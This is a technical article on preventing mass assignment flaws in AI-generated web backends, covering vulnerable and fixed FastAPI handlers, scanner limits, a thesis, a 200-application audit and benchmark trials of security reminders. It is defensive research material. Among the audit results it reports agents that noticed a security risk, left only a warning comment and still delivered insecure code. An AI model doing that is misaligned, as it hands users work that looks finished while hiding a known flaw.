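# Preventing mass assignment in AI-generated code: prompts, rule files, project templates and security-tuned models

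## What mass assignment is and how a code model can be steered away from it

Mass assignment is a security flaw in which a web server copies the fields a client sends into an internal object, usually a database record, without limiting which fields the client may set. The flaw is in the request handler, the server code that acts on one kind of web request. Many records hold privileged fields that only the server or an authorised user should set, such as a role, an owner, an account balance or a "verified" flag. If the handler copies everything, anyone who can guess the name of such a field can change it. The flaw is also called unsafe request binding, because programmers call the matching of request fields to object fields "binding".

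Developers were writing about mass assignment by 2008, long before language models wrote code. Corradini, Pasqua and Ceccato, in *Automated Black-box Testing of Mass Assignment Vulnerabilities in RESTful APIs*, trace it to a convenience in web frameworks, the libraries developers use to build servers. A framework matches incoming data to database columns of the same name, typically by default, so developers don't have to copy each field by hand. Code models now also write the code that handles this data. An instruction like "let users edit their profile" leaves the model to work out which fields a user may edit.

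The usual remedy is an input schema, which declares the fields a handler accepts and their types. Developers can steer a model towards writing one through the prompt, standing instructions, the code the model starts from, or the model's training.

### One request, three handlers

Suppose Ana has an ordinary account on a site where users may change their display name and nothing else. The site's own profile page sends `{"name": "Ana"}`. Ana composes a request by hand and sends this:

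```json
{"name": "Ana", "role": "admin"}
```

Here is a copy-all handler in Python with the FastAPI framework. The variable `users` stands in for the database table, and `current_user_id` looks up who has logged in.

```python
@app.patch("/me")
def update_me(body: dict, uid: int = Depends(current_user_id)):
    users[uid].update(body)
    return users[uid]
```

The `update` call overwrites every stored field that has a value in the request body, so Ana becomes an administrator. The login check doesn't prevent this, because Ana has logged in and is editing the right record.

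The next version has an input schema, but the schema wrongly declares `role`:

```python
class ProfileUpdate(BaseModel):
    name: str
    role: str | None = None

@app.patch("/me")
def update_me(body: ProfileUpdate, uid: int = Depends(current_user_id)):
    users[uid].update(body.model_dump(exclude_unset=True))
    return users[uid]
```

The `exclude_unset` option leaves out any field the client did not send. Although this keeps an ordinary name change from blanking the role, it does not stop Ana's attack.

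The safe version differs by one missing line:

```python
class ProfileUpdate(BaseModel):
    name: str

@app.patch("/me")
def update_me(body: ProfileUpdate, uid: int = Depends(current_user_id)):
    users[uid].update(body.model_dump(exclude_unset=True))
    return users[uid]
```

### Bind, drop or reject

When a request contains a field that the schema does not declare, the server can bind the field (store it with the rest), silently drop it, or reject the whole request with an error. The schemas above use Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. Pydantic's *Configuration* documents one setting that covers all three options: `allow` keeps the extra field, `ignore` (the default) drops it, and `forbid` raises an error.

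The name-only schema can either drop `role`, leaving only `{"name": "Ana"}` for the update, or reject Ana's whole request before it changes anything. Either way, `role` never reaches the record, so the attack fails.

The client gets a different response depending on whether the server rejects a request with undocumented fields or drops those fields. Corradini and colleagues argue for rejection because such a request violates the interface's specification. In their view, a correct server should answer with a client-error code, and accepting the request is a defect even if the field has no effect. Dropping the fields lets clients that send surplus data keep working, such as a form that posts the whole profile back. But it also makes testing harder, because the server reports success whether it dropped a submitted role or stored it, and the tester has to read the record back to find out which.

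Neither treatment helps if the handler checks the body against a schema but then updates the record from the raw body, because it still copies every field in the request, as the copy-all handler does.

Neither dropping nor rejecting undeclared fields helps with the schema that declares `role`. Pydantic checks that the value of `role` is a string, so it accepts `"admin"`. The type declaration does not check whether Ana has permission to set the field.

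Privileged fields tend to get into an input schema when a developer reuses the record's class to describe the input. FastAPI's tutorial page *Body* does this with a class called `Item`, which describes both the stored item and the update a client may send. This is harmless in the tutorial because every field of the item is meant to be editable. With a user record, the same pattern would let any user set `role`.

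Adobe's *Mass assignment*, a guide for developers on its Commerce platform, illustrates this mistake with a user table that has an `is_admin` column. The guide replaces a handler that copies every submitted field with one that accepts only declared properties, then shows that the attack still succeeds because those properties mirror the table and so include `is_admin`. The `id` and `email` fields are also dangerous, though less obviously. A client who can set `id` could update somebody else's record, and one who can set `email` could switch to an address without confirming it.

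To fix this, Adobe recommends a separate schema for each operation. The schema for editing one's own profile lists only the names. A separate endpoint for administrators, with its own schema and permission check, accepts `is_admin`. Clients then can't set a new column in the table until a developer deliberately adds it to a schema. The example code in the documentation for SQLModel, a Python database library, uses the same separation. Its update handler takes a `HeroUpdate` object, while the database stores a `Hero`.

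### CWE-915 and API3:2023

Security researchers file mass assignment under two headings, neither of which matches it exactly. One is *CWE-915*, "Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes", in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. It covers products that accept input naming several fields to set in an object but do not properly control which of those fields the input may modify. "Mass assignment" was originally the name of a feature in the Ruby on Rails framework. Users of Spring MVC and ASP.NET MVC call it "autobinding".

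CWE-915 also covers prototype pollution, a JavaScript attack that plants a property such as `isAdmin` on the template from which other objects inherit. For prevention, MITRE prefers allowlists, which name the fields a client may change, to denylists, which name the forbidden ones. A name-only schema is an allowlist. A denylist that blocks only `role` would let clients change a `balance` column if somebody added one later.

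The other heading comes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks. Its list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, includes API3:2023, Broken Object Property Level Authorization. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* describes it as a user reading or modifying an object's values without validated permission. Mass assignment had its own category until 2023. According to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, OWASP merged it with "excessive data exposure" because both come from the same missing check on individual properties. Within the merged category, mass assignment covers unauthorized writing, and exposure covers unauthorized reading, where a server returns fields the client should not see.

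*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) places API3 beside two coarser permission failures. If Ana can call a function reserved for administrators, the failure is at the function level. If she can edit another user's profile by changing an identifier, it is at the object level. With mass assignment, Ana is allowed to call the function and edit the object, and the failure is at the level of a single property.

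These boundaries affect how to read statistics. A count of API3 findings may include leaks unrelated to request binding. OWASP's general Top Ten for web applications puts CWE-915 under data integrity failures rather than broken access control, so a study that uses that scheme and reports only broken access control could omit mass assignment.

### Why the vulnerable handler passes its tests

Functional tests check required behaviour. For the profile page, a test would send a new name and confirm that the record now holds it. The handlers compare as follows:

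| Handler | Response to `{"name": "Ana"}` | Response to `{"name": "Ana", "role": "admin"}` |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole body | Name changes | Name changes, role becomes admin |
| Schema declares `name` and `role` | Name changes | Name changes, role becomes admin |
| Schema declares `name`, server drops extras | Name changes | Name changes, role stays |
| Schema declares `name`, server rejects extras | Name changes | Error, nothing changes |

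All four rows are the same in the middle column, which is the only one an ordinary test covers. To test the right-hand column, a developer would have to think of the attack and send a field that the profile page never sends.

The test's author would also need to know the rule. Liu and colleagues give a definition that makes this precise. Let P be the intended policy, which assigns "allow" or "deny" to every possible request q, and let P_impl be what the code actually does. The application is vulnerable if there is at least one q for which

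P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow.

For mass assignment, it is better to read q as the change a request asks for, because a server that drops the `role` field still accepts the request but refuses the change. The opposite error is over-restriction, where the code denies something the policy allows and a legitimate function stops working. An overcautious fix can cause this, for instance by preventing even administrators from editing `role`.

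The difficulty, as Liu and colleagues observe, is that web applications rarely document P, their intended policy, and the source code is often its only real specification. A model writing a new application has no existing source code to consult. "Only administrators may change a role" seems too obvious to state, so the instruction and the tests both omit it, and the copy-all handler satisfies both.

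### Where each intervention acts

A security reminder is text added to a single prompt that asks the model for secure code. It may be generic ("follow security best practices") or name particular weaknesses ("prevent mass assignment"). Benchmarks sometimes use an oracle reminder, which names the weaknesses their tests will check. Developers have no such list, so results with an oracle reminder show what a model can do with unusually good advice.

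A rule file adds to the standing context, the text a coding assistant loads before it starts any task. The file is in the project's repository, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It can contain the same sentence as a reminder, but nobody has to remember to type it. It can also record facts about the application, such as which fields are privileged. Like a reminder, it works only if the model follows it.

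A secure template consists of starter code and framework settings that restrict input binding before the model writes anything, such as a base schema class that rejects undeclared fields. If the generated handler uses that class, the protection applies at runtime regardless of what was in the model's prompt. However, the template cannot prevent the model from declaring `role` in a schema where it does not belong.

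A security-tuned model is a code model that its makers have trained further to produce fewer vulnerabilities. The training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so the developer doesn't have to add anything to the prompt or the project. Training can make the model write name-only schemas by default, but the model still has to infer a particular application's policy from the task.

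A general habit or a strict default is therefore enough to replace the copy-all handler with a schema, but leaving `role` out of that schema requires knowing who may change it.

### Three ways of finding the flaw

Static analysis searches source code for known faulty patterns without running it. A tool typically traces data from a source, such as a request body, to a sensitive destination, such as a database write. MITRE rates the method's effectiveness for CWE-915 as high, but says it finds "some instances". The copy-all handler should be easier to detect, since the whole body flows straight into the record. The schema that declares `role` is harder to detect, because the same code would be correct on a form for administrators.

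In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general difficulty with a different flaw, a missing check on who owns an invoice. A rule against inserting raw input into a database query holds for every application. But code that returns an invoice to any logged-in user is correct in an application where invoices are shared documents, so no rule written in advance can forbid it. Some tools work around this with lists of suspicious names. The detector in Xygeni's *Mass Assignment*, for example, uses configurable lists of protected fields, including `owner_id` and `created_by`. A project with unusual privileged fields has to add them to the lists.

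An executed exploit attacks the running program. For the profile example, a script sends Ana's request, reads the record back, and checks the role. Corradini and colleagues automate the search for candidate fields by comparing the fields an interface returns with its documented inputs. A field that appears only in responses is probably read-only. Their tool injects a value for that field and reads it back, then repeats the test with a second value in case the first matched the default.

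That method cannot detect a field that the server never returns. It also fails when software generates the specification from the code, because a wrongly declared `role` then appears as a permitted input. An exploit written by someone who knows the intended policy avoids the second problem.

In *BaxBench*, a benchmark of generated server programs, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) prefer exploits to static analysis because, they argue, scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but when one fails, another attack might still have worked, so exploit-based scores are an upper bound on security.

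In a manual test, a person probes the server and adapts to its responses. In PortSwigger's *Lab*, a training exercise, the student adds a hidden discount field to a shop order. The server returns no error, which could mean that it ignored the field. The student then sends the letter "x" instead of a number and gets an error, which suggests that the server is processing the value. Setting the discount to 100 per cent completes the attack. Human testers can also judge whether a field should be privileged, which scanners cannot, but manual testing is slow.

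### Measuring security together with function

A program that rejects every request resists Ana's attack but is useless, so studies need to test the same programs for both security and functionality. The functional pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass the tests of required behaviour. The correct-and-secure rate is the share of all generated programs that pass those tests and also resist every security test. Vero and colleagues call these pass@1 and sec_pass@1. Dividing the second by the first gives "secure among correct", the share of correct programs that resist every security test.

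All of these depend on what the security tests contain. If no test adds a field such as `role`, a handler that copies every submitted field counts as secure. A count of static-analysis warnings measures something different, because it does not show whether the program works.

An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. Out of 100 programs, 60 pass the functional tests, and 30 of those resist every attack. The correct-and-secure rate is 30 per cent, and secure among correct is 50 per cent. With a security reminder in the prompt, only 40 programs pass, and 28 of those resist every attack. Secure among correct rises to 70 per cent, but the correct-and-secure rate falls to 28 per cent, so a developer who generates one program is slightly less likely to get one that works and is safe.

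## Penetration tests and audits of generated applications

A code model may write an input schema even when the prompt does not ask for one, and may declare a privileged field in it. In the University of Turku master's thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) found examples by reading generated server programs and attacking them by hand.

A much larger audit, published in June 2026, examined 200 applications that people had built with AI agents and put online. It covered vulnerabilities of every kind and did not count mass assignment separately. It also included a controlled experiment on whether stronger models, added security instructions or different prompts prevent flaws.

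### Khan's 75 backends

Khan had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 write backends for web applications. Each model attempted five tasks: user login, role-based access control, file uploads, payments, and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another). Each model did every task five times, for a total of 75 programs, all in Python with FastAPI and a PostgreSQL database.

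The prompts contain almost no security wording. One exception is the webhooks prompt, which includes an instruction to validate the signature on incoming requests. Khan wanted to see what the models produce when a developer only describes the features, so the system prompt was empty too. The access-control prompt calls for a document management system in which "Admins can delete documents, Editors can update them, and Viewers can only read," with endpoints for those actions. It doesn't cover registration, who may create accounts or how a user gets a role. Only the login prompt includes registration, with an email address and a password, and it has no roles.

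Khan tested the programs in three stages. The first was static analysis of all 75 with two tools, Bandit and Semgrep. In the second, Khan used a third tool, Schemathesis, to attack the running programs automatically. For the last stage, Khan totaled each program's confirmed findings from the first two stages and picked the three programs with the fewest and the three with the most for each task. Khan then read the code of those 30 programs and attacked them by hand.

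Twenty-two of the 30 programs (73 per cent) had at least one verified flaw, including all six access-control backends. This rate can't be generalised to all generated backends, because Khan chose extreme cases and treats the manual results as illustrations of what can go wrong. The selection also makes comparisons between models unreliable. For example, Khan credits Gemini with no verified flaws in the payments task, but the appendix lists no Gemini payments program among the 30.

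Khan recorded whether each program started, but did not measure how many did what the prompt asked. All 25 programs from DeepSeek started, as did 24 from GPT-5.2 and 22 from Gemini. DeepSeek's programs also had the most flaws in the manual tests, with 21, compared with 13 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for Gemini.

### A privileged field inside a valid schema

Khan describes mass assignment in three of the access-control programs. GPT-5.2 wrote two of them, in its first and fifth runs. In both, the public account-creation schema, `UserCreate`, included a `role` field, and the handler accepted whatever role the client sent, so anyone could register as an administrator.

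DeepSeek's first run had the same flaw in a less visible form, because its schema inherited `role` from a parent class. Reduced to the relevant lines, the pattern looks like this:

```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: str

class UserCreate(UserBase):
    password: str
```

In Python, a class inherits the fields of any class named in parentheses after its own name. `UserCreate` therefore accepts a username, a role and a password, although its own definition lists only the password. Programmers use a base class like this to avoid repeating fields that several schemas share, such as the input for a new account and the server's description of an existing one. The role should appear in the server's description of an account but not in the input for creating one.

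Inheritance can also introduce the flaw later. Suppose `UserBase` initially contains only a username, so `UserCreate` is safe. A developer then adds `role` to the base class so that profile pages can display it. New users can now set their own role at registration, although nobody has edited `UserCreate`. The fully separate schemas that Adobe recommends avoid this, because adding a field to one does not add it to the others.

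To prevent mass assignment here, the instruction has to specify who may set the `role` field. It could read: "Registration accepts a username, an email address and a password. The server gives every new user the viewer role." An instruction to "use a schema" would have changed nothing, because all three programs already checked their input against an explicit Pydantic schema. Rejecting undeclared fields would not have helped either, since the schemas declared `role`.

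Khan similarly advises developers to define role assignments explicitly, not let schemas inherit them, and keep public schemas separate from internal database models. Some secure templates already include this separation. The thesis did not test whether models follow such advice when it is in the prompt.

The thesis is inconsistent about who could call these endpoints. The chapter says in its description of the automated attacks that only administrators could create users in all three models' applications, with no public registration, but it says in its description of the manual tests that anyone could register. If only administrators could create users, the schemas could be correct, because an administrator may legitimately choose a new user's role. DeepSeek's code fits the description of open registration, since the handler printed in the thesis takes a database connection but does not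 require a logged-in user. Khan does not print the corresponding handler for the two GPT-5.2 cases.

The prompt may explain the flaw, because an application with roles needs a first administrator and the prompt gives no way to create one. Letting people choose a role at registration solves that problem insecurely. So does writing an administrator's password into the code that runs at startup, another common flaw in the same task. Hard-coded credentials made up more than three-quarters of the confirmed static-analysis findings for access control. Khan does not draw this connection, and testing it would require a prompt that specifies how users get their roles.

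Khan's tests may have missed cases beyond these three. The list of planned attacks on access control includes changing identifiers in requests and forging login tokens, but not adding a privileged field, and the manual tests left out nine of the 15 access-control programs. The thesis is therefore good evidence that models produce this flaw and of how it works, but it does not show how often they produce it.

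### Why the scanners gave no signal

Bandit and Semgrep flagged 61 of the 75 programs, and 107 findings remained after Khan removed the false alarms. These fall into six weakness categories, mainly hard-coded credentials, permissive network settings and poor error handling. None of the categories concerns which fields a client may set.

The scanner results didn't even help Khan find the programs with mass assignment. The two GPT-5.2 programs with the flaw had no confirmed static-analysis findings and were among the three best-scoring access-control programs. The DeepSeek program with mass assignment had the worst score in the task, but because of other flaws.

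Bandit searches Python code for known insecure patterns. Its documentation groups the tests under headings such as misconfiguration, cryptography and injection, but has no group for authorization. Semgrep searches for the patterns its rules describe. Khan explains that a static tool can check that code matches its declarations but cannot determine that a public registration endpoint should not expose `role`.

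Schemathesis reads the interface description that FastAPI generates from the code, then sends requests that either match the description or deliberately break it. If the code wrongly declares `role` as an input, the description lists it as permitted, so a successful request containing `"role": "admin"` does not count as an error. Schemathesis also failed to log in to any of the access-control programs, so it could not test the endpoints that required a login.

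Some static tools check for mass assignment. CodeQL's *Insecure Mass Assignment* rule for Ruby covers operations that set many fields at once from arbitrary user input. The recommended fix is the `permit` method, which lists the fields a client may supply. This fixes handlers that copy every field, but the flaw remains if a developer adds `role` to the permitted list.

Other tools check the names of the permitted fields. Symbiotic Security's *Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes* describes a rule, with "low" confidence, for `permit` lists that contain sensitive names such as `admin` or `account_id`. Xygeni's detector searches request bodies in any language. It rates privilege fields such as `role` as high severity, but identity and financial fields such as `owner` and `balance` as low. Such a detector should flag all three of Khan's cases, but it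 could also flag a correct form for administrators.

An AI agent can read the schema, the handler and the login check together. *FastAPI (Python) Web Security Spec (FastAPI 0.128.x, Python 3.x)*, a set of instructions for such agents, lists mass assignment as something to look for in an audit. The agent would still have to infer from the rest of the application who is supposed to assign roles.

A scanner-based study that reports no mass assignment is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists the most common findings for 24 features of generated applications. Those for account registration are a debug mode left on and missing limits on repeated requests. Those for updating a database record are SQL injection (user input that changes a database command) and error messages that reveal internal details. Neither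 list includes mass assignment, although both features are natural places for it.

Khan argues that human reviewers can miss the flaw too, because they see a Pydantic schema and assume that it handles the input. Khan calls this the "human-in-the-loop paradox": the tidier and more conventional the generated code looks, the less suspicious its reviewer becomes. This is Khan's interpretation of the code, and the thesis includes no experiment with reviewers.

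### The audit of 200 deployed applications

The June 2026 audit drew on a collection of open-source applications built with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code or with Lovable, a service that generates applications from descriptions. About 12 per cent of the collected projects had a working public deployment, and the researchers audited 200 deployed applications. Projects in the collection had a median of 8,351 lines of code, and typically less than ten days passed between their first and last recorded changes.

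The paper's abstract and full text give different figures. The abstract reports 1,186 vulnerabilities and states that 91 per cent of the audited applications had at least one. The full text reports 1,471 vulnerabilities and puts the share of affected applications at 90 per cent. High or critical vulnerabilities make up 66 per cent of the total in the abstract and 77 per cent in the full text. The breakdowns by category and cause use the larger total.

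To reach that total, the researchers started with 1,934 candidate vulnerabilities. An AI agent checked whether user input could reach the faulty code and tried harmless probes on the live application. It discarded the clearly invalid candidates, which left 1,513. Two researchers with security expertise then independently examined each candidate's code and website, and counted it only if both judged it exploitable. This makes the findings more reliable than raw scanner warnings, although the process could not find flaws missing from the initial list.

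Unlike Khan's hand-picked programs, the audited applications can support an estimate of how common vulnerabilities are, at least among publicly deployed open-source projects built with these tools. Companies' private code may differ. The estimate covers vulnerabilities in general rather than mass assignment alone.

The audit's categories follow OWASP's general Top Ten and do not show how many vulnerabilities were mass assignment. The audit found only 12 data integrity failures, the category that includes CWE-915. But a reviewer might equally classify a flaw that lets a user become an administrator as broken access control. That was the largest category, with 530 vulnerabilities in 75.5 per cent of the applications, so neither number is a usable estimate of mass assignment. The 261 injection vulnerabilities also involve unfiltered input, but that input changes what a database command or web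 page does rather than setting a privileged field.

The researchers also assigned a cause to each vulnerability after reading the code, its history and the comments around it. They grouped the causes into memory defects, where a security requirement gets lost as the project grows; objective defects, where getting a feature to work takes priority over security; and knowledge defects, where the agent or the user doesn't recognize a requirement.

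| Group | Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A protection reaches some parts of the code but not others | 185 | 12.6% |
| Memory | Temporary or unfinished code goes live | 102 | 6.9% |
| Objective | The design suits a demonstration rather than real use | 237 | 16.1% |
| Objective | A fix for an error weakens a security control | 213 | 14.5% |
| Knowledge | The code breaks a security rule that the request left unstated | 646 | 43.9% |
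| Knowledge | Security depends on a step left to the user | 68 | 4.6% |
| Knowledge | The instructions themselves are insecure | 11 | 0.7% |
| Knowledge | The code relies on an invented technical fact | 9 | 0.6% |

Khan's cases fit the largest failure mode, which the researchers call "hidden security rules". The access-control prompt did not include the rule that new users may not choose their own role, and an ordinary registration test would not expose the omission.

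In one audited application, the agent added a key check for a new group of endpoints but left 11 older handlers without it. An agent could leave an application open to mass assignment in the same way, by adding a safe input schema for new handlers while older ones still copy the whole request.

One of the insecure instructions was in a project's rule file, CLAUDE.md. It was to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along the alphabet, and the agent followed it. A rule file that wrongly lists `role` as an editable field could similarly lead an agent to write insecure code.

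### Replaying the flaws under different conditions

Assigning a cause to a vulnerability after the fact cannot show what would have prevented it, so the researchers ran a test on 15 vulnerabilities from three applications, five from each group of causes. For each one, they restored the code to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent to build the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

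The baseline was Claude Code with its default settings, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model and a prompt such as a non-expert might write. Seven other conditions each changed one thing:

- The hardened harness added a package of security instructions to Claude Code. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools.
- Two conditions replaced the model, one with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and one with the larger Claude Opus 4.7.
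- Four conditions changed the prompt. The "professional" version contained technical details. The others added a request to the baseline prompt: for well-structured code ("polished"), for code ready for production, or for the agent to review its own changes ("self-check").

The researchers ran every combination three times, for 360 runs in total. The table shows in how many runs the flaw returned.

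| Condition | All runs (of 45) | Rate | Memory (of 15) | Objective (of 15) | Knowledge (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 40% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Hardened harness | 10 | 22% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller model | 18 | 40% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Larger model | 15 | 33% | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Professional prompt | 25 | 56% | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Polished prompt | 15 | 33% | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Production-ready prompt | 6 | 13% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
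| Self-check prompt | 8 | 18% | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Each condition differs from the baseline in only one respect, so the comparison can support a causal claim, which the audit alone cannot. But the sample is small, and the larger model's overall advantage of three runs could easily be chance. The evidence for the production-ready prompt is stronger, because it did better than the baseline on seven of the 15 flaws, worse on two and the same on six. The researchers selected flaws that they could feasibly reproduce, so the baseline rate of 40 per cent does not show how often such flaws occur in practice.

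The two most effective changes, the production-ready and self-check prompts, did not mention a specific weakness. Both worked better than the hardened harness, which added explicit security guidance. The researchers think these prompts push the agent to re-examine code it has accepted and finish work it has put off.

With the larger model, knowledge defects fell from nine runs to two, but objective defects rose from six to ten. In the two scenarios about hidden security rules, the flaw returned in four of six baseline runs but in none with the larger model. This is the most encouraging result for mass assignment, which the experiment did not measure separately. The overall figure gives each group equal weight, whereas knowledge defects made up half of the vulnerabilities in the audit. With the audit's proportions, the rate would fall from about 46 per cent at baseline to 31 per cent with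 the larger model. This is a bigger improvement than the table suggests, but it rests on only five scenarios per group.

The professional prompt produced worse results overall. The researchers suggest that its technical detail led the agent to follow the specification literally and pay less attention to security. But the number of runs with knowledge defects fell from nine to five, while the other two groups rose, so more detail is not always harmful. A specification that states who may change a role might prevent mass assignment, while one that only lists `role` among a user's fields might encourage it, but the experiment did not compare the two.

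No condition eliminated every flaw. The most persistent flaw was that the agent stored an access token, a credential for another service, unencrypted in the database. This happened in 17 of 24 runs, including all three with the larger model, but never with the production-ready prompt.

In 32 per cent of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent's record of its work showed that it had recognized the risk. It often left a warning or recommendation in a comment but still delivered the insecure code. A reminder that explains a risk may therefore achieve little unless it also tells the agent to fix the code before finishing.

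The researchers did not report a functional pass rate for any condition. All the prompts asked for the same features, but a cautious agent may still omit one or block a legitimate request. Exploit benchmarks can measure this loss of functionality because they run functional and security tests on the same program. The researchers' check also covered only the flaw under study, so a run could avoid that flaw and introduce another.

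## Benchmark trials of security reminders in the prompt

BaxBench is the best-known benchmark for measuring how a one-sentence security reminder in the prompt affects both the security and the function of generated code. Neither BaxBench nor its successor, AutoBaxBench, lists mass assignment among its weaknesses. A third benchmark, MT-Sec, includes mass assignment (CWE-915), but its main scores combine it with 26 other weaknesses.

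### How BaxBench tests a program

Vero and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios, each describing a small backend such as a forum, a shopping cart or a service for creating user accounts. A model has to build each one in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. Each task runs as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the application and a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists a server's endpoints with their inputs and outputs. It then writes the program in the required framework.
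2. The benchmark starts the program in an isolated container.
3. Functional tests send ordinary requests and check the responses.
4. Exploits attack the program through the same endpoints. Some also inspect its files, database or memory use, for example to see whether it stores passwords as plain text.

The tests and exploits depend only on the program's outward behaviour, so one set works for all 14 frameworks. Security experts wrote them by hand and made a few mistakes. One functional test, for a service that turns images into an animation, used the wrong unit for frame duration, so most programs that used the correct unit failed it.

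The OpenAPI specification describes the inputs of every endpoint, so a model that follows it closely already has most of an input schema, which can help it avoid mass assignment. Khan's access-control prompt did not include a list of inputs.

### The three prompts

Each task comes in three versions. The first has no security reminder. The second adds a generic one, which in later runs of the benchmark read "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The third adds an oracle reminder, written to match the exploits.

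Vero and colleagues call the oracle reminder "unrealistic" and treat it as an upper bound for prompting. If models still write exploitable programs when given this reminder, a developer's own list of weaknesses is unlikely to work better.

### What the generic reminder changed

In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional pass rate, 62 per cent. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

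*SecPI* (2026), a paper on training models for security, also compares a plain prompt with one that adds a generic security reminder. It tests four open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Three are "distilled", meaning their makers trained them on the output of a larger model. The last column below is the functional pass rate implied by the other two figures.

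| Model | Prompt | Correct and secure | Secure among correct | Implied functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Plain | 18.4% | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| QwQ 32B | Generic reminder | 18.1% | 64.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | Plain | 15.7% | 64.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | Generic reminder | 16.1% | 68.8% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | Plain | 7.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | Generic reminder | 7.2% | 58.5% | 12.3% |
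| Llama 70B, distilled | Plain | 8.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | Generic reminder | 8.6% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

With the reminder, a larger share of the correct programs were secure, but slightly fewer programs were correct. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so no model's rate of producing programs that were both correct and secure moved by more than half a point. Llama is the clearest example. The share of its correct programs that were secure rose by almost 11 points, but a developer who generates one program is hardly more likely to get one that is both correct and secure.

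The same reminder had a larger effect on CWEval, a benchmark of single functions. The correct-and-secure rate rose by 1.5 to 5.9 points for three of the four models and fell by 5.1 points for the distilled Qwen 32B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems, the reminder mostly lowered scores. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 73.1 to 69.0 per cent, and the distilled Qwen 14B from 52.0 to 46.2. A security reminder can therefore make code somewhat less likely to work, even on tasks that have little to do with security.

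### AutoBaxBuilder and a stronger model

All four of those models fail most BaxBench tasks, which leaves little room for a reminder to help. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a stronger model and automates the writing of such benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 invents a scenario, writes functional tests, and looks for ways to attack sample solutions written by four models. For each attack, GPT-5 takes one solution and either repairs the flaw or introduces it. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

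The researchers first applied this to the 28 existing scenarios. The generated exploits marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the original ones did, partly because they covered more variants of each attack. This confirms that the original security scores were upper bounds.

They then built AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 83 per cent of its programs passing the functional tests and 36 per cent also resisting every exploit. On the ten hardest scenarios, which have five endpoints on average, 83 per cent still passed the functional tests, but the share that also resisted every exploit fell to 25 per cent.

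Von Arx and colleagues did not set out to compare reminders. However, they report Sonnet 4.5's results on the original scenarios twice, once in the main evaluation and once with the generic reminder as a baseline for another experiment. If the main runs used the plain prompt, as the separate mention of the reminder suggests, the two sets compare like this:

| Exploits | Prompt | Functional pass rate | Correct and secure | Secure among correct |
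|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Main evaluation | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Original | Generic reminder | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| Generated | Main evaluation | 81% | 44% | 54% |
| Generated | Generic reminder | 78% | 54% | 69% |

With the reminder, Sonnet 4.5's correct-and-secure rate is ten points higher on both sets of exploits, while its functionality is one to three points lower. This is only a rough comparison of one model, but the gain is much larger than the near-zero effect on weaker models. A plausible reason is that Sonnet 4.5 can add a security check without breaking the program.

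The baseline was used in an experiment that replaced the reminder with an instruction to write tests of "the correctness and security" of the programs, and gave the models coding tools through the agents Codex and Claude Code. On the original exploits, the share of GPT-5's programs that were both correct and secure rose from 52 to 59 per cent, but Sonnet 4.5's fell from 70 to 54. GPT-5 improved only because more of its programs passed the functional tests, 74 per cent compared with 57. The share of those programs that were also secure fell from about 91 to 80 per cent. Because the tools and the instruction changed together, their effects can't be separated, but a model told to test its own security evidently does not always test for the right attack.

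*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports new runs of the oracle reminder, each with 28 programs. The reminder raised the number of programs that were both correct and secure from 17 to 23 in one setting and lowered it from 18 to 15 in another.

### How close the exploits come to mass assignment

BaxBench covers 13 kinds of weakness and AutoBaxBench covers 11. Both lists include SQL injection, path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder) and incorrect authorization, but neither includes mass assignment (CWE-915).

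Improper input validation is the entry closest in name to mass assignment. When von Arx and colleagues developed exploits against FastAPI solutions to the original scenarios, input validation exploits succeeded against 48 per cent of the functionally correct programs, compared with 4 per cent for incorrect authorization. But input validation usually concerns the value of a field that the client may set, such as a negative quantity in a shopping cart, rather than whether the client may set the field at all.

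The weakness labels alone can't rule out an exploit that adds a privileged field, since experts who reviewed a sample of the generated exploits judged the label correct in only 81 per cent of their assessments. But neither benchmark is designed to test for such a field, so the results on reminders apply to mass assignment only by analogy. A reminder that reduces SQL injection shows that the model can act on general security advice, but not that it can identify which fields a user may edit.

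### Where reminders did little or harm

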